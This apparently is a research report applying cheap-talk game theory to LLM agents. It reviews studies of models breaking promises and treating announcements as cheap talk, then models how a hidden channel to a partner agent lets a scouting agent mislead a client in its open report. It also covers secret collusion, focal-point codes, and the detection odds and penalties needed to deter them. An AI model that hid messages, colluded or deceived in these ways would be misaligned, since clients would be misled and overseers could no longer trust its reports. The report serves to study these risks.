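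*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, let the models make their own promises. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games for 10 rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements, acted, and then learned what everyone had done.

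How often models broke their promises depended at least as much on the game as on the model. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the diner's dilemma but only 15.3% in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in the weakest-link game, but it broke 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must accept a loss to spare the whole group a larger one. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

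Many of these breaks appear deliberate. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the private plan had described the break in over 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5% of breaks planned. The plans are generated text and may not reflect how the models reach their decisions.

Experience made some agents keep their promises more often and others less often. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10% of its promises at the start to more than 30% by the fifth round.

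Broken promises did not always lower payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one in almost every round. They broke 98.4% of their promises and earned 2.99 each, nearly the maximum for full cooperation. The GPT-5.2 agents broke promises about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some agents treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A firm that combines agents from several providers therefore can't assume they interpret announcements the same way.

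### Messages that steady behavior

Non-binding messages can change how agents act. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B) play four two-action games for ten rounds. The experiment covered 19,200 pairs, and in half of them both agents sent one sentence before each round. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

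Much of the average improvement comes from Qwen and Granite, which switched actions 94.4% and 91.7% of the time without messages. They usually alternated between the two actions from start to finish, even in a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. Messages largely ended this alternation. Gemma and Falcon improved by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and five became less steady.

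Communication also made the better joint outcome more common and raised average payoffs in every game. But less switching only means that agents repeated their actions more often, and an agent can repeat an action while announcing the opposite every time. Some of the effect may not come from the messages' content. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with unrelated filler text and replayed the decisions, the filler reduced Falcon's switching about as much as the real message had. In Qwen, the real message worked better than filler, so its content did matter there.

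### Readers that keep believing

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies readers who face a sender that always lies. Four agents play five rounds of a stag hunt, and each broadcasts one word before every round. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3, and an agent that hunts the stag while any other hunts a hare gets nothing. In earlier work by Madmoun and Lahlou, adding the one-word broadcast raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

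El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a script that always broadcasts "stag" but always hunts the hare. Cooperation among the other three fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Over all five rounds they still hunted the stag half the time, although their written reasoning showed they had noticed the betrayal.

After being betrayed, Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually switched to hunting hares for good, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B usually kept returning to the stag. In the main experiment, the models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, and those that kept returning to the stag earned 0.45. After four rounds of betrayal, Qwen wrote that one player had hunted hares throughout, but that the player's latest friendly message might be a sign of growing trust. El Mir and colleagues ran only 20 trials per condition, and their game requires unanimity,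 which makes one liar unusually destructive.

They also found that agents may stop cooperating because they know there are messages they can't see. In one version with no liar, each agent saw messages from only two neighbors. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit, and in 100% when it didn't. The comparison isn't clean, because the prompt that disclosed the limit also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. That wording alone could make agents much more suspicious.

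### Why revealing advisers can break promises

The adviser and promise experiments measure different things. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked whether a reader who knows the sender's habits can recover the state, while Shi and colleagues asked whether the sender did what it had announced. Taken literally, nearly every number the advisers wrote at a bias of 0.01 was false, because it was not the state. GPT-5.2's promises in the diner's dilemma conveyed almost no information, whether true or false, because it announced the cheap dish nearly every time.

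The incentives also differ. An adviser with a 12-day bias wants more slack when the delay is longer, so it has some reason to let the manager know the delay. A diner wants the others to order cheaply regardless of what it plans to order, just as an agent that earns 1 per signature wants the manager to sign whatever the supplier is like. In theory, promises in the diner's dilemma should therefore convey nothing. In the weakest-link game, an agent that promises high effort and then makes little gains nothing from the others' effort, so it has no motive to mislead them. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in this game. The theory thus accounts fairly well for the broken promises, but not for the advisers' behavior.

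### More honest than the theory, or not yet trained to exploit it

One explanation for the anomaly is that training has made language models more honest than the senders in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people also often reveal more than they would in equilibrium, although Condorelli and Furlan read some of the same evidence as slight undercommunication. The other explanation is that the models have not learned to use their messages strategically because they have not yet been trained on the payoffs of such games.

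The second explanation fits the evidence better. An honest adviser with a 30-day delay would write "30", not "42". Reasoning models can produce the strategic messages when given a hint to do so, and Condorelli and Furlan's programs, which did train on payoffs, ended up revealing much less as the bias grew. Some language models already exploit trust in other games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices in each of the first nine rounds of repeated games, but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate.

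Still, practice doesn't necessarily make agents less honest. Claude's promises in the diner's dilemma became more reliable once the agents had seen each other's behavior. Condorelli and Furlan's programs had six symbols and no language, so they didn't start with a language model's tendency to speak plainly. Training might preserve some of that tendency.

Results from one model are also a poor predictor of how the next will behave. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across the 25 models Affonso tested. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the adviser experiment were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. The promise and stag hunt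 experiments used even older models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, and the small models in Lorè and colleagues' experiment were never close to the most capable available.

None of the experiments on language models trained them on the payoffs of a cheap-talk game. A direct test would train a language-model sender and reader together at a fixed bias and measure whether the information in the messages falls from 0.82 toward the equilibrium value of 0.18. Any experiment on hidden messages would also need a comparison run with the same training but no hidden channel, because open messages might lose information through training alone.

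## How a hidden listener changes the open message

With a single reader, whether a message can be informative depends on how closely the sender's interests match the reader's. Adding a second reader makes it also depend on how much the sender cares about each of them and whether the sender can message one of them secretly.

### One sender and two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) asks why people make some claims in public and others in private. Its model has two states, one sender and two readers, here called the partner and the outside reader. Each reader chooses between two actions, one right for that reader in state 1 and the other in state 2. Neither reader cares what the other does. In state $i$, the sender gets $v_i$ if the partner takes the right action and $w_i$ if the outside reader does. The sender gets 0 from a wrong action, so a negative $v_i$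 or $w_i$ means that the sender prefers that reader to choose wrongly.

In a private conversation with the partner, the sender has a reason to tell the truth in both states if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are positive. With the outside reader, $w_1$ and $w_2$ must be positive. In public, the same message moves both readers. The truth then brings $v_i + w_i$ and a successful lie brings 0, so a separating equilibrium exists exactly when

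$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

Two positive numbers have a positive sum, so a sender who would be honest with each reader alone would also be honest in public. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases:

- *Full communication*: the sender can be honest with each reader in private, and therefore also in public.
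- *No communication*: the sender cannot be honest with either reader in private, or in public.
- *One-sided discipline*: the sender can be honest in private with only one reader, but that relationship matters enough to keep it honest in public.
- *Mutual discipline*: the sender cannot be honest with either reader in private, but it can be in public.
- *Subversion*: the sender can be honest in private with one reader, but the other reader's presence makes honesty in public impossible.

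One example is a firm that speaks to investors and to a rival that may enter its market. The firm always wants to discourage the rival, so the rival would learn nothing from a private conversation with it. If the firm depends mostly on investors, with whom it can be honest, its public statements inform the rival too (one-sided discipline). If keeping the rival out matters more, investors can't believe the public statements either (subversion).

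Mutual discipline requires a sender who is tempted to mislead its two audiences in opposite directions. For example, a firm wants credit raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm in private, but exaggerating profits in public to please the raters would also raise the union's wage demands, which gives the firm a reason not to exaggerate.

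Some of these results depend on having only two states. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) found that with three states, a sender may be able to tell each reader something credible in private but nothing credible in public. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears when senders can certify their statements.

### A supplier report with a hidden addition

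Farrell and Gibbons compared public with private talk. Hidden signaling combines the two, because the partner reads both the open text and the secret message. The following example applies their model to AI agents, with payoffs invented for this report.

A supplier is equally likely to be good or bad. A scouting agent learns which and files a report. A client reads the report and decides whether to order, and a partner agent reads it and decides how to prepare for the delivery. The scouting agent gains 2 whenever the partner's preparation suits the supplier's true quality. It also gains 1 if the client orders from a good supplier and loses 1 if the client refuses a bad one. The client gains 1 by ordering from a good supplier, 2 by refusing a bad one, and 0 otherwise.

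The agent always wants the client to order, so the client could not believe the agent's message if no one else read it. But the partner reads it too. If the supplier is bad and the agent says so, the partner prepares correctly and the client refuses, so the agent gets 2 − 1 = 1. If the agent writes "good" instead, it misleads both readers and gets 0. When the supplier is good, the agent gets 3 for telling the truth and 0 for lying. The agent therefore reports honestly, which makes this a case of one-sided discipline.

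Now suppose the agent can send the partner a hidden message that always arrives and that the partner trusts. If the supplier is bad, the agent can write "good" in the report and secretly tell the partner the truth. The partner then prepares correctly, the client orders, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1, so the agent writes "good" about every supplier.

A client who understands this learns nothing from the report. Without information, the client earns an average of ½·1 = 0.5 by ordering and ½·2 = 1 by refusing, so the client refuses every supplier.

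| Situation | Client's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Open message only | 1.5 | 2 |
| Hidden message, client still believes the report | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hidden message, client ignores the report | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent benefits from the hidden message only while the client is unaware of it. During that time, the client does worse than it would with no report. Once the client has adjusted, both are worse off than they were with only an open message. The agent loses only when the supplier is good, because it can no longer recommend a good supplier credibly. When the supplier is bad, the agent still gets 1, as it did when it reported honestly.

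The agent would therefore gain from being unable to signal secretly. A promise not to signal secretly isn't enough, because nobody can check whether the agent keeps it if its hidden messages are undetectable. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) describes purely public talk as a way for a sender to commit itself not to tell each reader a different lie. The sender loses that commitment if it can also send hidden messages.

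### How reliable the hidden message must be

Suppose that the hidden message reaches the partner only with probability $r$, and that the partner follows the open report when nothing else arrives. The agent has to write the report before it knows whether the hidden message got through. If it lies in the report and tells the partner the truth secretly, it gets $v_i$ with probability $r$ and otherwise nothing. Honesty brings $v_i + w_i$, so the agent stays honest in state $i$ as long as

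$$v_i + w_i \ge r v_i, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-r)\,v_i + w_i \ge 0.$$

When $r = 0$, the condition is Farrell and Gibbons's condition for honesty in public. When $r = 1$, only $w_i$ remains, and the agent treats the client as if the two of them were alone. When $r$ is between 0 and 1, the partner's presence restrains the agent only to the extent that the hidden message might fail.

A bad supplier in the example stays honest as long as $2(1-r) - 1 \ge 0$, which means up to $r = 1/2$. An agent with more at stake in the partner's decision needs a more reliable channel before it will risk a lie. If the supplier gained 10 rather than 2 when the partner acted on the truth, it would stay honest up to $r = 0.9$.

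If the partner finds both kinds of mistake equally bad, the client's average payoff drops from 1.5 to 1 as soon as $r$ passes 1/2. For any $r$ between 1/2 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the agent writes "good" about all good suppliers and half of the bad ones, and the client acts on a fraction $2 - 2r$ of the favorable reports. At these rates, the agent is indifferent about lying and the client is indifferent about ordering. A favorable report is still right two times out of three, so the text remains informative, but the client earns no more than if it refused every supplier without reading the reports. No equilibrium in which the partner trusts the hidden message gives the client more.

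This threshold protects the client only if the agent is unsure whether its hidden message will arrive. An agent that gets confirmation before it writes the report will lie about a bad supplier whenever the message got through. It then reports favorably on all good suppliers and a fraction $r$ of the bad ones, so a favorable report is right with probability $1/(1+r)$. The client orders only if this probability is at least 2/3, which again means $r \le 1/2$. Up to that point the client still follows the reports, but its payoff, $1.5 - r$, falls as $r$ rises.

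The same calculation applies to a client who deals with many scouting agents and knows only that a fraction $r$ of them have a reliable hidden channel. If $r$ exceeds one half, the client stops ordering from anyone. Agents without a hidden channel then lose credibility too, even though they report honestly.

### Why collapse depends on the partner

A hidden channel never removes the equilibria that existed without it. If the partner reads only the open report and the agent puts nothing meaningful into its hidden messages, neither gains by changing alone. The agent can inform the partner only by writing the truth in the report, and the partner has no reason to read the hidden messages. The client can go on believing the reports. Goltsman and Pavlov make the general point that a sender with public and private messages can always reproduce what public messages alone achieve.

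The open message therefore stops being informative only if the partner starts to read the hidden messages. One reason to expect this is that a hidden message can be credible even when the partner did not expect it. Suppose that the open report reads "good" and the hidden message reads "The supplier is actually bad." If the supplier were good, the agent would get 1 instead of 3 by sending this, because it would mislead the partner. If the supplier is bad, the agent gets 2 instead of 1. The partner can therefore conclude that the hidden message is true, which makes it a credible neologism in Farrell's sense, addressed to one reader.

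The client has no such reason to believe the agent, because a plea such as "This time I mean it, the supplier is good" would benefit the agent in both states if the client believed it. The agent can therefore persuade its partner to abandon the honest equilibrium, but it cannot persuade the client to return to it.

This argument assumes that the partner recognizes and understands the hidden message and knows what the agent gains in each state. Without these conditions, the collapse is possible but no longer predicted. The two agents may keep using the open report because neither expects the other to do anything else.

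### Partners with other interests

The partner in the example believes the hidden message because the agent wants it to know the truth. Without that motive, the open report may be safe. Suppose the agent always wants the partner to prepare for a bad supplier. The agent still gains 2 if the partner correctly prepares for a bad supplier, but it loses ½ if the partner correctly treats a good one as good. The client's side is unchanged.

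With only an open message, the agent's payoff from honesty is 1 − ½ = ½ when the supplier is good and 2 − 1 = 1 when it is bad, while its payoff from lying is 0 in both cases. This is mutual discipline, since neither reader could trust the agent in private. If the agent also has a hidden channel to its partner, it would like to write "good" in the report and tell the partner "bad" whatever the supplier is like, so the partner learns nothing from the hidden message. If the partner keeps following the open report, the agent still does best by reporting honestly.

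Applying the same reasoning to each of Farrell and Gibbons's cases shows that the danger arises only in particular cases. In the table, a reader is "aligned" if the agent could be honest with that reader in private. The table also assumes that the hidden message always arrives.

| Case with only an open message | Aligned reader | What the hidden message changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Both | Nothing |
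| One-sided discipline | Partner | The outside reader stops learning the state |
| One-sided discipline | Outside reader | Nothing, because the partner doesn't believe it |
| Mutual discipline | Neither | Nothing, because the partner doesn't believe it |
| Subversion | Partner | The partner learns the state |
| Subversion | Outside reader | Nothing, because the partner doesn't believe it |
| No communication | Neither | Nothing |

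Information collapse happens in only one of the seven rows. It requires that the outside reader was relying on the partner's presence to keep the agent honest, and that the partner has good reason to believe what the agent tells it secretly. Unfortunately, this combination may be common among AI agents, because firms often build agents to work together toward a shared score and then show the agents' reports to someone else.

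In the subversion row with an aligned partner, the hidden message is beneficial. Suppose the scouting agent loses 3 instead of 1 when the client refuses a bad supplier. Admitting that a supplier is bad then gives the agent 2 − 3 = −1, so it lies in the open report even without a hidden channel. The client refuses every supplier and earns 1, and the partner has to guess. A hidden channel lets the agent tell the partner the truth, which raises the agent's average payoff by 1 without lowering the client's. Farrell and Gibbons give human parallels. A person may write a less honest letter of recommendation if its subject will read it, and public negotiations between heads of state may turn into posturing. In such cases, closing the private channel ends the honest communication and doesn't make the public communication more truthful.

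Open language does not always protect an observer. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) proves that two parties with shared aims can sometimes reach their preferred decision through talk that the observer fully understands, without revealing whether the decision went against the observer's interests.

### Reports on matters of degree

With two states, the open message reveals either everything or nothing, apart from mixed cases like the one above. Goltsman and Pavlov extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two readers, which makes it possible to measure partial losses.

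Return to the delayed parts, but suppose that the agent now wants 30 days more slack than the manager does. A planning agent chooses how many days' worth of spare parts to hold, and here the agent and the planner agree that the reserve should equal the delay. If the agent cares equally about the two decisions and both readers respond to a message with the action $m$, the agent's loss is

$$(m-\theta-0.3)^2 + (m-\theta)^2 = 2\,(m-\theta-0.15)^2 + 0.045.$$

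The agent wants $m$ to be as close as possible to $\theta + 0.15$. It therefore reports as it would to a single reader if its bias were 15 days, the average of 30 and 0. Goltsman and Pavlov proved this averaging rule for a broad class of payoffs.

At a bias of 30 days, a manager reading the report alone would learn nothing. If the planner reads the same report, there is an equilibrium with two intervals, in which the agent can credibly say whether the delay is under or over 20 days. The manager's typical error then falls from 29 days to 21. But if the agent can also secretly send the planner exact figures, and the planner always believes them, the open report affects only the manager. The full bias of 30 days then applies, and the manager's typical error returns to 29 days.

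Opposite biases can cancel out completely. If an agent wants one reader to choose 50 days more than that reader would like, and the other to choose 50 days less, its average bias is zero. It can therefore report every delay exactly in public, although neither reader could believe a private report from it.

In this model the agent is sometimes better off with a separate channel, because the value of giving the planner exact figures can outweigh the loss of credibility with the manager. Goltsman and Pavlov calculate that an agent with no bias toward the planner prefers public talk when its bias toward the manager is between 25 and about 29 days. Between about 29 and 50 days, it prefers to speak to each reader privately, so at 30 days it would keep the hidden channel by a small margin.

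Public and private messages can also support each other. One of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, restated for delays, has an agent with a bias of 25 days toward the manager. The agent openly reports whether the delay is under or over 27 days. If it reports "under", it also privately sends the planner the exact figure. If it reports "over", the planner ignores any private message. The agent is tempted to exaggerate short delays to get more slack from the manager, but it reports honestly because it would otherwise lose the chance to inform the planner precisely. The manager's typical error is about 18.5 days, slightly better than the 19 days in the best purely public equilibrium.

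So a hidden channel can leave the outside reader a little better informed. But this arrangement is fragile, because when the agent openly reports "over 27 days", both the agent and the planner would gain if the planner listened to the private message after all. If the planner did listen, the agent would have no reason to report short delays honestly, and at a bias of 25 days the manager would again learn nothing.

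### When senders prefer to speak in public

In some settings, the ability to tailor messages to each reader never benefits the sender. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies a chairperson who investigates a project, decides whether to propose it, and needs a certain number of committee members to vote for it. Once she has proposed the project, she wants every vote she can get, so in private she would send each member whatever message was most persuasive. The members would know this and disregard what she sent, so they would learn nothing from private messages beyond the fact that she proposed the project. She can therefore use public messages to achieve any outcome that she could achieve with private ones.

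When payoffs rise or fall in proportion to the state, public talk can be strictly better for the chairperson exactly when two members each share some of her interests but conflict with each other. By publicly siding with one of them, she can win that member's trust. Du and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Chan and others, who found private communication better for a sender that can commit in advance to how it will report. AI agents that can't make such commitments are in the chairperson's position only if their readers decide together by vote. The supplier in the earlier example is not, because the client and the partner agent decide separately.

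Senders sometimes prefer to tell nobody anything. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. An honest announcement would make the loser leave, but if the boss stays silent, both may stay for the chance of promotion. Honest public talk can be an equilibrium in such a case, but the boss may avoid it anyway. Closing a hidden channel makes an honest report possible, but an agent that benefits from vagueness may still choose not to write one.

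### Whether readers notice the other audience

All these results assume that readers work out how the other audience affects the sender. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested this with 48 Princeton students, who played games with one reader and then with two. In the game with one-sided discipline, the sender earned 25 points if the aligned reader acted correctly and 15 if the other reader acted wrongly. The sender would earn 25 points by telling the truth but only 15 by fooling both readers, and so should have been honest.

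Senders told the truth 92% of the time when there was a second reader, compared with 72% when they faced only the reader whose mistakes they profited from. But that reader acted on the message only 17% of the time, down from 56% without the other reader. Most of these readers treated an honest message as a lie. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these readers looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other reader, who was keeping the sender honest.

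Readers did better with mutual discipline. Senders told the truth 43% of the time to one reader alone, 63% to the other alone, and 94% in public, and both readers usually believed the public message. In the subversion game, adding a reader with opposed interests reduced truth-telling from 97% to 80%, a smaller drop than the theory predicts. Mistakes became less common with experience, especially in the games where they had been most common. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) also found that public talk disciplined senders, but much less than predicted.

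The supplier example is a case of one-sided discipline, the case in which readers in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment did worst. A client that considers only its own conflict with the scouting agent would refuse every supplier from the start and earn 1, with or without a hidden channel. To gain from an honest report, the client has to know that a partner agent also reads it and that the scouting agent has no other way to inform that partner.

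Language models can also adjust their public statements to their audience without being told to. Ghaffarizadeh and Izadkhah (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had ten models debate and also give off-the-record answers that the other participant never saw. In the baseline condition, a model's public and off-the-record decisions differed about 3% of the time. When the setting gave the model a social reason to agree, such as a career risk or an obligation to a sponsor, they differed about 40% of the time, although the prompt did not state agreement as a goal. The experiment did not test hidden signaling, because the off-the-record answers did not go to a partner who could act on them.

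## When agents can and will use a hidden message

The scouting agent in the supplier example could lie in its report without misleading its partner, because the partner noticed, understood and believed a hidden message. The two agents need a *convention*, a shared understanding of what the hidden signal stands for, and enough common interest for the partner to believe it. The sender's gain must also exceed the penalty it expects, and the channel must have enough capacity for the message. If any of these conditions is missing, the client can still rely on the report.

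In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) were the first to work out when agents built on language models can and will use a hidden message. They define secret collusion as agents coordinating against their designer's rules and concealing it in messages that look innocent. The models of the time were not very good at hiding messages, but they were improving quickly.

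### Conventions without an agreement

Two agents can't openly discuss a secret code while someone reads their messages. Motwani and colleagues point out that the agents may not have to, because each may be able to work out which code the other would find obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. In the standard example, two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random guesses would match 1% of the time, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

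Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same answer, multiplied by the number of answers, so random choice scores about 1. On the Amsterdam questions, people who were trying to coordinate scored 1.85, a group of Llama models 2.24 and a group of Qwen models 1.92. Models from one family coordinated better than models from a mixture of families. A firm that runs the scouting agent and its partner on the same model therefore makes it easier for them to develop a shared code.

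The head start may be small, because picking the same item from a short list is much easier than agreeing on how an ordinary sentence will carry a second meaning. More reasoning didn't help. After long deliberation, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often chose the first item listed, although the order was random.

Agents that interact repeatedly can settle on a convention even when no answer stands out at first. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired agents at random within a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list of ten letters, and both gained points if their picks matched. Agents remembered only their last five rounds, and the prompt didn't tell them they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single name by about the fifteenth round.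 Groups of 200 also reached consensus.

These agents learned after every round whether they had matched. Two agents developing a hidden code need similar feedback, such as seeing whether the partner acted on the message. Agents that meet once and never learn the outcome can rely only on focal points.

### Why an outsider may guess wrong

The option that stands out to a model may not stand out to a person. One question from Aharon and colleagues offers the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People trying to guess each other's choice mostly picked 2000. Many models picked 1979, the only prime number. An overseer looking for the code a person would choose could easily miss the one two models would choose.

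Testing models one at a time may not be enough to predict which convention a group will adopt. When Ashery and colleagues offered agents only two names, the agents showed no significant preference in their first round. By their third round they leaned toward one name, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of success and failure. The group then settled on that name more often than the other. A large enough minority that always used another name could also overturn an established convention, so a correct prediction may not stay correct.

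*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains why an observer who can't rerun the training generally can't tell which convention the agents learned. Most cooperative tasks have many equally good conventions, and which one the agents learn depends on accidents of training, such as the network's starting values, random events and quirks of the data.

People can still observe a convention they couldn't predict. Anyone who watched Ashery and colleagues' agents could have read the winning name off their answers. A hidden code must also pass for ordinary text, which the naming experiment did not test.

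### Numbers in place of words

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents would develop a code if they could send only numbers. Pairs of GPT-4o agents, each with a cooperative or a selfish personality, played the stag hunt and three other games. In the prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting, and in Harmony each does better by cooperating. In Snowdrift each player would rather leave the work to the other, but would do it alone rather than leave it undone.

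The experiment had eight communication conditions. In one, agents wrote in English, and in another they sent nothing. In the other six, they saw sequences of ten numbers, in decimal or hexadecimal, from one of three sources: agents told to communicate, agents told to produce random numbers, or a random number generator. For every combination of game, personalities and condition, the team ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games, for a total of 6,720 games.

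When agents were told to communicate, the numbers they sent were far from random. On a scale where 1 means every symbol is equally common, their decimal messages in single-round games scored between 0.39 and 0.54. Numbers the agents intended as random scored about 0.96, and truly random ones about 0.98. Agents favored numbers from the payoff table. In the Harmony game, where the payoff for mutual cooperation is 5, the number 5 made up 65% of all symbols, and 83% in the repeated games. Hexadecimal messages were much more varied, with scores of 0.84 to 0.93.

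The evidence that these numbers helped agents coordinate is weak. In single-round games, decimal messages lowered cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish agent in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation changed from round to round in each condition with how it changed when agents wrote in English. The correlation was 0.49 for decimal messages, 0.38 for hexadecimal messages and 0.44 for no messages, so the pattern without messages resembled the English one about as closely as the patterns with numeric messages did.

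In October, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) released a larger version that added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It also corrected the payoffs for Snowdrift, which in the January paper describe a prisoner's dilemma. All four models concentrated their decimal messages on a few symbols, mostly payoffs, but the effect on behavior differed among the models in size and direction. In single-round prisoner's dilemmas, selfish Claude agents cooperated 53% of the time with decimal messages and 2% of the time with English. English raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents from 0% to 14%.

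The October study also tested whether an agent's action depended on the numbers it received. In single-round games, the action was significantly related to the message in 21 of 60 testable combinations when the sender was told to communicate, in 23 of 57 when the sender was told only to produce random numbers, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from a random generator. Telling the sender to communicate therefore made no visible difference. Some of these links may not reflect influence, because the second agent wrote after seeing the first agent's numbers and its reply could echo what the first agent was already inclined to do.

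A message can have structure but no content. In 18 of 50 stag hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent only 4s, the reward for hunting the stag together. It then hunted the stag in nine of those 18 games.

The agents in these experiments hid nothing. They sent numbers as instructed, both agents in a pair ran on the same model, and no outside reader relied on an open message. The results show that agents easily form a common vocabulary, but not that they would develop a working code unprompted or conceal one in a report.

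Other studies report behavior closer to secret cooperation. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents can sometimes find willing partners through public messages whose purpose they could plausibly deny. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 31 games in which competing agents had taken up a secret channel and found collusive messages in all of them. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seller agents can drift into keeping prices high without any explicit channel.

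### The motive to signal secretly

A shared code lets the partner read a hidden message, but the partner believes it only if the sender gains when the partner knows the truth, as the scouting agent does. The sender also needs a motive to use the code. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective into a primary goal, such as profit, and conditions on how to achieve it, such as not breaking rules. If collusion serves the primary goal and the agent is punished only when someone notices, secret collusion scores higher than honest behavior, even if the agent places no value on deception itself. Their argument assumes that secret collusion is never discovered. If it might be, the outcome depends on the risk of discovery and the size of the penalty.

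### How large a penalty deters

When the supplier is bad, the scouting agent gets 1 for an honest report and 2 for a successful lie with the truth hidden in it. Suppose that someone discovers the hidden message with probability $d$, and that the agent then pays a penalty $G$ but keeps its gain. Hidden signaling brings $2 - dG$ on average, so honesty is at least as good when

$$2 - dG \le 1, \quad\text{or}\quad dG \ge 1.$$

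The smallest penalty that deters the agent is therefore $1/d$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. If discovery also cancels the gain, for instance because the client can still withdraw the order, the agent ends up with $-G$ when caught, and the smallest penalty that deters it falls to $(1-d)/d$.

| Probability of discovery | Penalty needed if the agent keeps its gain | Penalty needed if discovery cancels the gain |
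|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 |

Taking back the gains from a lie helps a lot when discovery is likely but hardly at all when it is rare. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for holding companies in a supply chain to account, derives one condition for when the gains are taken back and another for when they are kept. It recommends setting penalties by the stricter condition wherever nobody takes back the gains.

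This arithmetic assumes that honest agents are never punished. Suppose that a monitor also accuses an honest agent with probability $f$. Honesty then brings $1 - fG$, and deterrence requires

$$(d - f)\,G \ge 1.$$

With $d$ at 10% and $f$ at 9%, the penalty has to be 100 to deter hidden messages. An honest agent would then lose an average of 9 per report to false accusations but earn only 2 from honest reporting. If hidden messages are undetectable in the strict sense, $d = f$ for any test of the text, and no penalty, however large, can deter them.

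An overseer must then detect hidden signaling from something other than the wording. It could pose as a partner and see whether the agent signals to it, but Schroeder de Witt notes that this fails once agents can verify whom they are talking to. The real partner's behavior may reveal the signaling, or the partner may disclose it, since it can read the hidden message.

### Penalties that an AI agent can feel

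A designer may have no way to impose a penalty of 1,000 that appears in a formula. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists possible substitutes for fines and prison: lowering the agent's score, taking away its tools, memory or communication channels, or excluding it from the system temporarily or permanently.

The threat of exclusion deters an agent more when the agent has more work to lose. With 50 suppliers left to report on, the scouting agent can expect to earn 100 from honest reports, so the threat deters a single lie if the probability of discovery is at least 1%. With five suppliers left, that probability has to be at least 10%. If the operator can restart a slightly altered copy under a new name, exclusion takes away almost no work. Idowu and colleagues see this as a basic obstacle, because nobody has settled how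 much an agent must change before it counts as a different one. It is also hard to establish which agent, or which part of its training, was responsible for coordination that nobody programmed.

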